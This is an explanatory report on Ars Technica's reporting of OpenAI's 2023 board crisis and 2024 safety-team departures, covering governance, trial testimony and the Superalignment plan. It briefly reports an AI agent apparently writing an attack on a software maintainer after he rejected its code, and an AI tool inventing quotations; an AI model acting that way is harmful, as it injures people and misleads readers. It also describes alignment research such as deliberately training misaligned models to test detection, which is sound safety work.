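# Ars Technica and the reporting of OpenAI's 2023 board crisis and 2024 safety departures

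## Ars Technica, OpenAI's structure and what is known of the coverage

Ars Technica is a news website that covers technology, science and technology policy. Ken Fisher and Jon Stokes founded it in 1998, and the magazine publisher Condé Nast bought it in 2008. It has covered two episodes at OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned five days later. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI much more capable than people, left within hours of each other.

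Reporters covering these events had to decide whether the dispute was over AI safety or something more ordinary, such as trust between a chief executive and the people meant to supervise him. This is a choice of framing, meaning what a news story treats as the central conflict, cause or lesson. The Ars articles were not available for this account, which is based on other sources and contains no claims about the articles' wording, tone or emphasis.

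In its early years, Ars Technica took most of its news from other technology sites, and a writer would add a few paragraphs of comment and a link to the original. Condé Nast later bought Ars and two other sites for $25 million and put Ars in the same group as Wired. After the sale, the staff did more of their own reporting and interviewing. Ars still runs relayed reports, which are short items that pass on another outlet's reporting and credit it. Some are only a sentence or two long. Advertising pays for most of the operation, and reader subscriptions have provided additional income since 2001.

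### OpenAI's structure in 2023

Much of what reporters had to explain in November 2023 was OpenAI's legal structure. Four board members had removed the chief executive of a company worth about $80 billion, and Microsoft, its largest backer, had no vote.

A charity, OpenAI, Inc., sat at the top of OpenAI's structure. The founders set it up in Delaware in December 2015. Its founding papers, which accompany OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity register, give it no shareholders and forbid it to pass income or assets to any private person. OpenAI later phrased the charity's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as autonomous systems that surpass humans in most economically valuable work. The BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* reports that donors pledged $1 billion at the start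 and that the founders expected to spend only a small fraction of it in the first few years.

By 2019 OpenAI had raised its estimate of the cost. It announced a new "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, saying it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn a return, but only up to a limit agreed in advance. For first-round investors the limit was 100 times their investment, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Anything beyond that would go to the charity. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

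Besides capping profits, OpenAI gave control of the company to the nonprofit's board. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to OpenAI's charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial interest in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) is a contract for a company whose members include OpenAI employees. Its first page contains a blunter warning to investors than the one four years earlier: the company "may never make a profit" and is under no obligation to try.

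By November 2023 the capped-profit business consisted of several companies, and accounts differ on where Microsoft fitted in. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a post on a Columbia Law School blog, describes OpenAI LP as the majority owner of a further subsidiary and Microsoft as the minority owner. Mathews (2023), in *How OpenAI’s unusual governance structure backfired*, used a corporate chart that Fortune had reviewed to place Microsoft among the minority investors in a holding company. In December 2023 Microsoft said it held no stake in OpenAI, a discrepancy that may depend on whether a right to a share of profits counts as ownership. The difference hardly matters for the events of that week, because the nonprofit board governed whichever company Microsoft had invested in.

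Six people sat on that board on the morning of 17 November. Three ran the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three did not work there: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

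In March 2019, OpenAI listed eight directors, five of them outsiders, enough to carry a vote on their own. Later departures, including those of the investors Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis, left three outsiders and three insiders. The outsiders then needed one insider's vote to make a majority, and Sutskever provided it. When OpenAI (2023) announced the dismissal, it described most of the board as independent. This was true of the four directors who remained, but only half of the six who had held seats that morning were outsiders.

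Under OpenAI's bylaws of January 2016, four of the six directors could remove a director without the meeting that a board majority normally has to call, and so without warning the other two. The bylaws made every director a "member" of the corporation, which is roughly what a shareholder is in an ordinary company, and gave members the power to remove a director with or without cause. Members could act without notice or a meeting if as many of them signed as would carry a vote. If the six acted as directors instead, they needed either a meeting held on notice (48 hours if given by phone or electronically) or the written agreement of all six.

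Taken together, these rules permit the following sequence:

1. Four members sign a written consent that removes the other two from the board.
2. The four signers are now the entire board, so any decision they all sign is unanimous.
3. As directors, they dismiss the chief executive in writing, again with no meeting. Under the bylaws the board can remove any officer with or without cause, subject to whatever rights an employment contract gives.

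The outcome on 17 November matches this account, since Altman and Brockman both lost their seats and four directors remained. But the account is reconstructed from the 2016 bylaws, not from a record of what the four signed, and there is reason to doubt that the bylaws were still unchanged. They cap the board at seven, yet OpenAI had eight directors in March 2019, so the members had probably amended them by then. The founding papers also conflict. Under the certificate of December 2015 the corporation "shall not have any members", but the bylaws made every director a member four weeks later. The majority rule seems reliable, since the BBC also uses it to explain the firing. The part about notice rests on the 2016 bylaws and on the fact that Altman got only minutes of warning.

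Nobody outside the board had a formal means of stopping any of this. The charity had no shareholders to appeal to, so The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* called the board "answerable only to itself". Venture capital firms such as Tiger Global and Sequoia had bought their shares through tender offers, in which existing holders sell to newcomers, and had no board seats. In the investment materials Fortune reviewed, Mathews found nothing equivalent to a "key man" clause, which protects investors if a named executive leaves.

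Microsoft had no seat either, despite having invested billions of dollars. Its leverage came from OpenAI's need for its data centres, where OpenAI trained and ran its models and for which it had no alternative. Mathews's colleague Jeremy Kahn argued that weekend that relying on one corporation for most of its cash and computing gave that corporation control, whatever the documents provided. He wrote that if the directors brought Altman back and resigned, that would prove the structure had failed. Altman did come back, and most of the board that had dismissed him left. Still, Kahn's test gives Microsoft too much of the credit. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave, and the board's legal control would have meant very little without employees. Microsoft's offer to hire them made the threat believable, so it is hard to separate the pressure from staff from the pressure from Microsoft.

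Some of this changed soon afterwards. By the time IBTimes UK published *OpenAI Redefines Relationship With Microsoft On Updated Website*, OpenAI was describing Microsoft as a non-voting observer on the board, with no control. On 28 October 2025, OpenAI made a larger change by replacing the capped-profit design. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the charity is now the OpenAI Foundation. At the time of the change, it held 26% of the new OpenAI Group, and Microsoft held roughly 27%. The Foundation appoints the Group's directors and can replace them. All holders now own ordinary stock, without the cap.

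Dismissing OpenAI's chief executive has apparently also become harder. According to court papers described in a Shopifreaks newsletter item, *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), it now takes two-thirds of the Group's non-employee directors. A newsletter is weak evidence, and the analysis came from an expert witness for Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI. In any case, present-day descriptions of OpenAI's governance are a poor guide to the structure reporters were describing in 2023.

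### The "Ctrl-Z" article

On 18 November 2023, the day after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, Ars Technica published an article by Benj Edwards whose headline described the board as trying to hit "Ctrl-Z" (the keyboard shortcut for "undo") by negotiating his return as chief executive. Wikipedia's entry on Altman's removal cites the article only for the claim that he was ambivalent about returning and would want significant changes at the company, which it attributes to The Verge, another technology site.

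So the article probably relayed another outlet's reporting, at least partly. The Verge reported that the directors were talking to Altman, and Ars passed the news on. The article's web address also suggests this, since it contains the word "reportedly" and such addresses often preserve an earlier headline.

There is nothing improper in relaying The Verge's report. When a story is changing by the hour, a site with no inside source can either repeat what others have found or publish nothing. But a reader who saw the claim about Altman's ambivalence in both The Verge and Ars still had only one source for it. If The Verge's informants were wrong or were promoting a particular account, Ars passed that on to its readers. Those informants were presumably close to the negotiation and had an interest in its outcome. News of a negotiation also goes out of date quickly. By late on Sunday 19 November,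 the talks had collapsed and the board had named somebody else as chief executive. This did not make the report of talks false, but it meant the report was a poor guide to what came next.

The rest of the entry's reference list gives a rough idea of who was breaking news. Of the first hundred references, fourteen are to Bloomberg, twelve to The Verge, twelve to The Information, a subscription site that covers technology companies, and one to Ars. For May 2024, the entry cites Business Insider, The Verge and CNBC. These counts are weak evidence that Ars mostly repeated other people's work on this story, because volunteer editors pick references to support particular sentences and tend to prefer whoever published first. An original analysis of OpenAI's governance, or a careful explanation of what the Superalignment team did, could go uncited for years because nobody needed it to support a fact.

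One citation cannot show how Ars covered the two episodes. The "Ctrl-Z" article is one item from the second day of a five-day crisis, about whether Altman would return, and the sentence that cites it has no bearing on why he was dismissed. Describing Ars's framing would require collecting every article it ran on the two episodes, separating original reporting from items relayed from other outlets, and noting which explanation each article put first and to whom it attributed that explanation. The same would have to be done for a few other outlets over the same days, because a framing shared by the whole press could otherwise be mistaken for one particular to Ars.

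### The Condé Nast deal and the 2026 retraction

Condé Nast, which owns Ars Technica, signed a multi-year content partnership with OpenAI in August 2024. This commercial tie might make a reader wary of Ars's coverage of OpenAI. Neither company disclosed the terms, so outsiders cannot tell how large the tie is.

The deal came nine months after the firing and three months after Sutskever and Leike left, so it cannot have influenced what Ars published in November 2023. Influence on the May 2024 coverage is slightly harder to rule out, because such partnerships take time to negotiate and talks may already have begun. But nothing on record shows that they had, or that anyone in the Ars newsroom knew of them.

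Some newsrooms had such a tie much earlier. The Associated Press's report on the day of the firing (O'Brien, 2023) ended with a notice that the agency had a licensing and technology agreement with OpenAI covering part of its text archive. That agreement made the AP's coverage of the firing more exposed to a conflict of interest than Ars's, and the AP followed the usual practice of disclosing it to readers.

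Readers can fairly consider the deal when reading anything Ars has published about OpenAI since August 2024, including articles that look back on the earlier events, and should expect a similar notice in that coverage. Even in that period, the owner's contract does not necessarily dictate what Ars writes. The New Yorker, also a Condé Nast magazine, published a long and unflattering investigation of Altman's honesty in April 2026.

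The retraction is more serious because it involves the writer of the "Ctrl-Z" article. On 13 February 2026 Ars published a story about an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, which had apparently written an attack on a volunteer software maintainer after he rejected its code. An AI tool had invented several quotations that the story attributed to the maintainer. Ars withdrew the story the same day, and Fisher, its editor-in-chief, published a note about the retraction two days later. By early March the site had dismissed Edwards, then its senior AI reporter and one of the story's writers, over his part in it.

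None of this is evidence that the 2023 article contains anything false. The retraction concerned one story, published 27 months later, and no link has emerged between the invented quotations and Edwards's earlier work. It does remove some of the trust a byline normally earns, which matters more when readers can't check an article's claims themselves. The claim about Altman's ambivalence came from The Verge, and the board's announcement is still on OpenAI's website, so readers can consult both directly. If a remark came from a private interview and appeared only under Edwards's name, it would be reasonable to confirm it with the person quoted before relying on it.

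The invented quotations that Ars published in February 2026 are relevant to other writers' articles from 2023 or 2024 only as evidence about the site's editing. They got past whatever checks Ars had in place, which is some reason to doubt those checks, although the same-day withdrawal is somewhat to the site's credit.

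## Why the board fired Altman: the competing explanations

The directors gave a reason the day they dismissed Altman, but no example of what they meant, and people have offered competing explanations ever since. One is that directors who were worried about safety tried to restrain a company under commercial pressure. Another is that the board had stopped believing what Altman told them. Investors and many employees were more concerned with the board's own conduct, which they said was bad and had endangered the company.

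### The events of 17 to 29 November 2023

- 17 November: OpenAI announced that Altman was leaving because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the directors in their work. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board expected Brockman to give up the chair and stay on as an executive, but he resigned within hours, as did three senior researchers.
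- 18 November: The directors discussed Altman's return, the subject of the "Ctrl-Z" article. That weekend they also spoke to Anthropic, a rival company founded by former OpenAI staff, about a merger.
- 19 November: Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. The talks failed, and the board appointed a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the video-streaming site Twitch.
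- 20 November: Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman for a new AI research team. OpenAI's employees circulated a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned, and 745 of the 770 signed it. Sutskever was one of them, three days after voting to fire Altman, and he apologised publicly for his part.
- 21 and 22 November: The board agreed to take Altman back, and Shear's term ended after less than 72 hours.
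- 29 November: Altman and Bret Taylor, the new chair, set out the terms in messages to staff. Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined the board with Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. D'Angelo alone of the four who had fired Altman kept his seat. Altman and Brockman did not get theirs back, and OpenAI promised an independent review.

Much of the evidence about the board's motives came out years later, in *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had abandoned the charity's mission to enrich insiders. Most of the people involved testified under oath, first in pretrial depositions and then before a jury in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. SecurityWeek reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers warned the lawyers early on that this was "not a trial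 on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". The lawyers had good reason to ask about honesty and less room to ask about danger, so counting how often each came up would overstate the case that the board fired Altman because it didn't trust him.

### Safety as the motive

The directors owed their duty to a mission about AGI, and in the autumn of 2023 Altman was raising money to pursue it faster, including for a computer chip company. In *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2023), Mathew Ingram writes that Toner, a director, wanted to go much more slowly because she feared that acceleration would produce a system dangerous to humanity. He cites reporting in The Atlantic that the release of ChatGPT a year earlier had widened existing ideological rifts at the company. In October 2023 Toner and her co-authors published a paper that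 presented Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's. Altman reportedly confronted her about it and tried to get her off the board.

The best evidence for a safety motive comes from after the firing. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered that it would be consistent. The staff letter reported her remark at the time, and Sutskever confirmed it in his October 2025 deposition, part of which a reader of the LessWrong forum posted as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. He also described the merger proposal, under which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He was "very unhappy about it", but recalled that the other directors were a lot more supportive, Toner most of all. He said the proposal soon failed because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

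If the board's only complaint had been Altman's lack of candour, it would have wanted a new chief executive, but it would have had less reason to accept the company's destruction or to hand the company to a competitor whose approach to safety one director had just praised. Still, the account of the merger talks rests largely on Sutskever's memory, and he did not know which side made the first approach. The board may also have considered a merger only after the crisis began, without having planned one.

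The safety explanation is stronger without the claim that a research project called Q* prompted the firing. On 22 November Reuters reported, citing anonymous sources, that the project might have played a part. It seemed to show that OpenAI's system could do basic mathematics unaided, which some observers considered a major step towards AGI. Ingram noted that other sources soon disputed both the size of the advance and its connection with Altman's removal. Toner later rejected the idea that a technical advance had frightened the board. Sutskever's testimony also counts against it. He said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The departure of several directors gave him that majority, which is enough to explain the timing without a technical advance.

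During the weekend of the crisis, OpenAI told employees that the firing had nothing to do with its safety practices. Fortune (2023) quoted the statement, which attributed the firing to a "breakdown in communications between Sam Altman and the board". The statement is weaker evidence than it looks, because it came from the company, where senior executives were pressing for a new board.

### Loss of trust in Altman

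Toner gave her fullest public account in May 2024, on a podcast called The TED AI Show. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports her claim that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied outright. She said that the directors learned about the release of ChatGPT on Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Each time, she said, he had an innocuous-sounding explanation, which was why the board had put up with it for so long. She also said that after her paper came out, he lied to other directors to get her removed, when the board was already seriously discussing whether to fire him.

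The quarrel over the paper therefore supports two different explanations. Ingram's review presents it as part of a struggle over how fast to develop AI, while Toner says the harm came from what Altman told other directors afterwards. Sutskever's position complicates both explanations, because he thought Toner's article was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish and had at one point supported removing her.

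Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Toner described at the trial "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause. McCauley told the jury of "repeated crisis events" caused by Altman's behaviour and of a toxic culture in which others copied his dishonesty, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Murati testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). The same article gave some support to Toner's account of ChatGPT's release, reporting testimony from Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release happening without any communication to the board.

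Before the firing, the outside directors, probably D'Angelo in particular, asked Sutskever for screenshots to support his case against Altman. He produced a 52-page memo whose first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another, and he recommended dismissal. He sent the memo to the three outside directors by disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman knew about the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

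Altman denies the charge. His cross-examiner said that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all sworn that he lied to, misled or deceived them, and The Mendocino Voice reported that he disagreed with all four. California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk* quotes him testifying, "I was not trying to deceive the board." He said he felt bad about "the misunderstandings".

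Much of the memo relied on one source, Murati, so the four witnesses were not fully independent. Most or all of the screenshots came from her, as did the allegation that the startup investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar conduct. She had heard this from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever did not check it with him. Sutskever "fully believed" what Murati told him, and said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is. But the directors' own complaints don't depend on Murati, because they knew for themselves whether anyone had told them about ChatGPT and what Altman had said to them about Toner.

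The witnesses also had their own interests. Toner and McCauley were defending a decision that led to them losing their board seats. Murati has a competing AI company, and Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. Sutskever, by contrast, had reasons to favor OpenAI. His stake in the company was worth about $7 billion when he testified, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), and he believed that OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. He still stood by the memo's central charge, which makes him the most persuasive of the group on what the board believed, though not on whether every item in the memo was true.

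### The case against the board

The complaint that the board acted badly is partly about how it fired Altman rather than why. Directors can have a sound reason for firing someone and still handle it badly, so this view is compatible with either of the others. It is also the best supported of the three.

Sutskever called the process "rushed" and attributed that to the board's inexperience. His memo suggested people the directors might want to talk to, but he didn't know whether anyone had done so. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to several of the people it named, he replied that it had not occurred to him. He had expected the staff not to feel strongly either way. Murati, who had supplied most of his material, wanted Altman to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller justification than they had given. She testified that the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".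 Investors also feared for a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, which gave any employee hoping to sell a financial reason to want Altman back.

A harsher version adds personal motives. In the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer raised Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and its links to Anthropic through Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. She helps run Anthropic with her brother Dario. The implication was that Toner favoured a rival. Sutskever also had a grievance, since Altman had reduced his role in October 2023 and the memo accused Altman of undermining him. Neither point shows that the complaints about honesty were false, and the suggestion about Toner does not explain the votes of D'Angelo and McCauley.

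The directors' best defence is that they kept their plan secret because they distrusted Altman. If they were right that he could explain anything away and would work to remove his critics, warning him would have let him block the firing. That justifies not telling him, but it is a much weaker justification for failing to prepare an explanation for 770 employees or to give Murati better reasons when she asked for them.

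### Framing in the press

Ingram concluded in November 2023 that those in favour of accelerating AI research "appear to have won the day", because Toner and Sutskever, two of the strongest advocates of caution, were gone. He also quoted the technology analyst Benedict Evans, who thought the affair had come from an attempt to slow AI down and would speed it up instead. Ingram qualified his conclusion by noting that Altman and Brockman had lost their board seats and that the new directors had agreed to an investigation.

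This was a reasonable forecast, but as an explanation of the firing it assumes that the two sides were fighting over the speed of AI research, which was in dispute. Ingram did mention the board's complaint about candour and noted that the board had not explained itself. Without details of that complaint, journalists writing that month had far more material on the split between caution and acceleration, which already had well-known spokesmen and a literature. The directors' silence probably did as much as any editorial preference to make safety the leading story.

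Research on AI news in general gives some idea of how far such a framing might be habit. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) covers 12,924 English-language articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Of these, 8,924 were about AI and 4,000 were on other subjects, for comparison. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, summarised the moral of each story in a sentence and reduced it to keywords. The researchers then counted the AI stories with at least one keyword they had classed as cautionary.

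Cautionary morals were 15.1 percentage points more common in North American AI stories than in those from the other regions. The gap fell to 5.0 points after the researchers adjusted for the more negative tone of North American articles. North American articles on other subjects were even more likely to be negative than those about AI, with an estimated chance of 40.8% compared with 33.1%. Most of the extra caution is therefore associated with the generally negative tone of North American news.

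The study does not single out the OpenAI crisis, and Ars Technica is not among its sources. Its North American sources are The Wall Street Journal, The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Globe and Mail. Its measure would also do little to distinguish between the explanations here, because its cautionary keywords include "trust", "transparency" and "accountability" as well as "safety" and "risk". An article would count as cautionary whether it attributed the firing to fear of AI or to a dishonest chief executive. Piper and Pearman have released their dataset, so someone could code its articles on the firing for this distinction.

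### The review, the dossier and the verdict

The new board's committee, Taylor and Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the directors fired Altman because trust between them and him had broken down, not because they were worried about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the speed of its work or its finances. WilmerHale also found that the board had acted within its discretion but in haste, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

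That last phrase means only that the directors were not obliged to fire him, which leaves open whether they had good reason to. The published summary gives no finding on whether Altman lied. It does endorse the board's statement of 17 November as an accurate account of the board's reasons, which is more favourable to the old directors than the headline result suggests. Toner and McCauley responded in a joint statement, carried by Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024), that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". The New Yorker later reported that the investigation had produced no written report, so outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of the finding on safety, in which the company has an obvious interest.

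In April 2026 The New Yorker described a dossier of about 70 pages that Sutskever and others had compiled at the board's request, alleging that Altman had misled executives and directors, particularly about safety. Sutskever's memo on Altman ran to 52 pages, and he wrote a separate one about Brockman, which may account for the difference in length. Other outlets summarized the 16,000-word article with different emphases. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) focused on Altman's character, quoting "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Tech Brew presented the article as an argument that OpenAI had systematically abandoned its safety-first mission. The article supported both readings, so someone who saw only one summary would have come away with a different explanation of the firing than someone who saw only the other.

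On 18 May 2026 the jury in Musk's lawsuit found for OpenAI and its executives because he had sued after the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim, had expired. The verdict does not settle whether Altman misled the board, as directors had said.

### Was safety a separate cause?

The safety and trust explanations differ on whether the directors would have objected to the risks Altman was taking even if he had been open about them. The clearest test is GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in the days before the firing. Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. A director who objected to the missing review would have been acting on safety concerns, while one who objected only to the false statement would have been acting on a loss of trust, even though the lie was about safety.

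Sutskever's memo classified the episode as lying, under a heading that accused Altman of misleading Murati about what Jason Kwon, another executive, thought about the DSB, the safety board concerned. In his deposition, Sutskever said he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through that board and had never asked Kwon. He would probably have found out if his main concern had been that the model was unreviewed. Toner likewise complained in 2024 that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about safety processes. David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert paid by Musk's side, testified that if the allegation was true, the board could not have accepted such conduct even if the model had turned out to be safe.

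Safety was probably not an independent cause, but it seems to have made the dishonesty harder to tolerate. McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing just as the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Sutskever testified that the way Altman behaved would hinder any large ambition, and he counted building AGI safely as one.

The board gave lack of candour as its reason on 17 November, before the staff revolt, and Sutskever had already put lying on the first page of a memo he never expected the public to read. Both support the explanation that Altman was fired for lying, though there is some reason to be suspicious of it because it suits nearly everyone. OpenAI would rather not have had a crisis over the safety of its products, and after the revolt the former directors had good reason to prefer a complaint about lying, which any board might make,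 to one about the end of the world.

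## The 2024 departures and the end of the Superalignment team

Sutskever lost his board seat in the settlement that brought Altman back, but he remained an OpenAI employee for another six months. When he and Leike left in May 2024 and OpenAI closed their team, several news outlets treated it as a sequel to Altman's firing, though the evidence for that connection is mixed. Readers need to know what OpenAI had promised the team to judge both the connection and Leike's complaints.

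### The promise of July 2023

Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The usual method in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes it towards the answers they prefer. This works only as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever wrote that they expected people to be unable to do this for AI systems much smarter than humans.

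They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems. The plan was to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then use a great deal of computing power to have it align more capable systems. They described three steps:

1. Train the system on tasks that people find hard to judge, with other AI systems helping to evaluate its work.
2. Check the result by automating the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings.
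3. Deliberately train some misaligned models, to see whether the checks catch them.

OpenAI pledged to spend "20% of the compute we've secured to date" on the problem during those four years. The pledge covered a fifth of the computing power, mostly specialised chips, that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would become a smaller share of the total as the company acquired more chips. OpenAI also expected many teams to contribute to the work, so it's unclear how much was meant for Superalignment alone. Later summaries often described the pledge more broadly, as a fifth of the company's computing for the team.

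Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen anonymous sources who said the team never received anything close to 20%. One said nobody had told the team whether the pledge meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. If it meant 5% a year, only about 4% would have been due when the team closed after ten months. The headline claim that OpenAI "never delivered" is therefore stronger than the evidence for it.

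OpenAI reviewed computing budgets quarterly, and researchers could ask for extra capacity between reviews. Kahn's sources made the more damaging claim that executives routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. The team published research in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of computing capacity held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

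### The resignations and OpenAI's reply

On Tuesday 14 May 2024, a day after unveiling its GPT-4o model, OpenAI announced that Sutskever was leaving and that Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, would become chief scientist (OpenAI, 2024). Leike followed within hours, posting only "I resigned". He explained why on Friday 17 May in a series of posts on X.

That same Friday, OpenAI confirmed to Wired, which has the same owner as Ars Technica, that it had disbanded the team and that other research groups would absorb its work. Quartz and other outlets relayed the news. Wired also reported that John Schulman, another co-founder, would lead research on the risks of more powerful models, according to Gizmodo (2024). OpenAI reassigned the team's remaining members, about 25 people, within the company.

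The two leaders gave very different accounts of the company they were leaving. Sutskever called its trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and said he was confident that it would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". He said he was leaving for a project that was personally meaningful to him. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his complaint that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat" to products. Leike also said that his team had sometimes struggled for compute.

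Leike's complaint covered the next generations of models as well as a distant superintelligence. In the posts collected in *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*, a running log on LessWrong, he wanted much more effort spent on preparing for those models, including their security, monitoring and effects on society.

Sutskever's statement is weak evidence that all was well. He had voted to fire Altman six months earlier, and in 2025 he stood by the memo accusing Altman of lying, so his public praise was probably at least partly a courtesy. But this doesn't show that he left for the same reasons as Leike. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* attributed the complaint about safety to both Sutskever and Leike, when only Leike had made it.

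Altman first replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". On 18 May he and Brockman published a longer answer, which Neowin reprinted in full. They said that OpenAI had raised awareness of AGI's risks, called early for international governance and worked hard to release GPT-4 safely. They pointed to the Preparedness Framework, a set of procedures adopted in 2023 for assessing dangerous capabilities, and promised more safety work as models improved. They also wrote that it would be acceptable if meeting their safety standard delayed releases.

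They did not mention the Superalignment team or the computing pledge, or say whether Leike's team had been short of computing power. Kahn thought they were shifting the emphasis from theoretical work on future systems to testing models already in development. That is a fair inference from their stress on "empirical understanding", but they also promised research on different timescales and named scalable oversight, one of Superalignment's main subjects, as an unsolved problem.

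### Displaced or reorganised?

In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued that OpenAI had given up on safety in favour of profit. He reasoned that OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world for someone worried about AI risk, because it had the most advanced models to study and plenty of money, and its staff would be well placed to raise an alarm. Yet Leike had left, as had Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who said he had lost trust in the company's leaders. Salib concluded that they would have left only if OpenAI had clearly stopped supporting safety work.

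He rejected the possibility that the team had become obsolete and its leaders were trying to stay relevant, because both men could have moved to equally prestigious work on making AI more capable. He also allowed that people inside OpenAI might honestly disagree about the danger, but thought closing the team after ten months would still be irresponsible.

The argument skips some steps. Sutskever had an obvious reason to leave apart from the state of safety research, since he had tried and failed to remove his boss. Someone who thinks OpenAI does too little on safety may also leave because a rival such as Anthropic looks better, even if OpenAI has not abandoned the work. Closing a team is irresponsible only if its work stops or suffers, and whether that happened is in dispute.

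OpenAI said it was integrating the Superalignment team's research more deeply into its other teams and had begun "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). If so, OpenAI did not break up the team simply because its leaders had resigned, as Salib's account suggests. It would also mean that Leike resigned while OpenAI was already dismantling his team, which may have been part of why he left. The 2023 announcement partly supports OpenAI's account, because it described Superalignment as an addition to existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT.

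Axios noted that Google and Meta had also spread safety staff across their organisations, arguing that the work should not be isolated in one team. Critics replied that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a say in decisions. Superalignment had been a dedicated team and still could not get the chips it asked for. Kahn's sources thought that once Sutskever was gone, the team had no one with enough influence to argue for its share.

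Leike's posts and Kahn's sources are good evidence that OpenAI gave this team's research low priority when computing power was scarce. They are weaker evidence that commercial work got the computing power instead, because Kahn's sources did not say how OpenAI used the chips it denied the team. Salib's claim that OpenAI had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously goes well beyond this evidence.

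### What former staff could say

Reporters had trouble testing these accounts because OpenAI made many departing employees sign non-disparagement agreements, which barred them from criticising the company. Kelsey Piper of Vox reported on 17 May that the ban lasted for life and that even acknowledging the agreement breached it. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. That equity was likely worth millions of dollars, according to the passage that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog.

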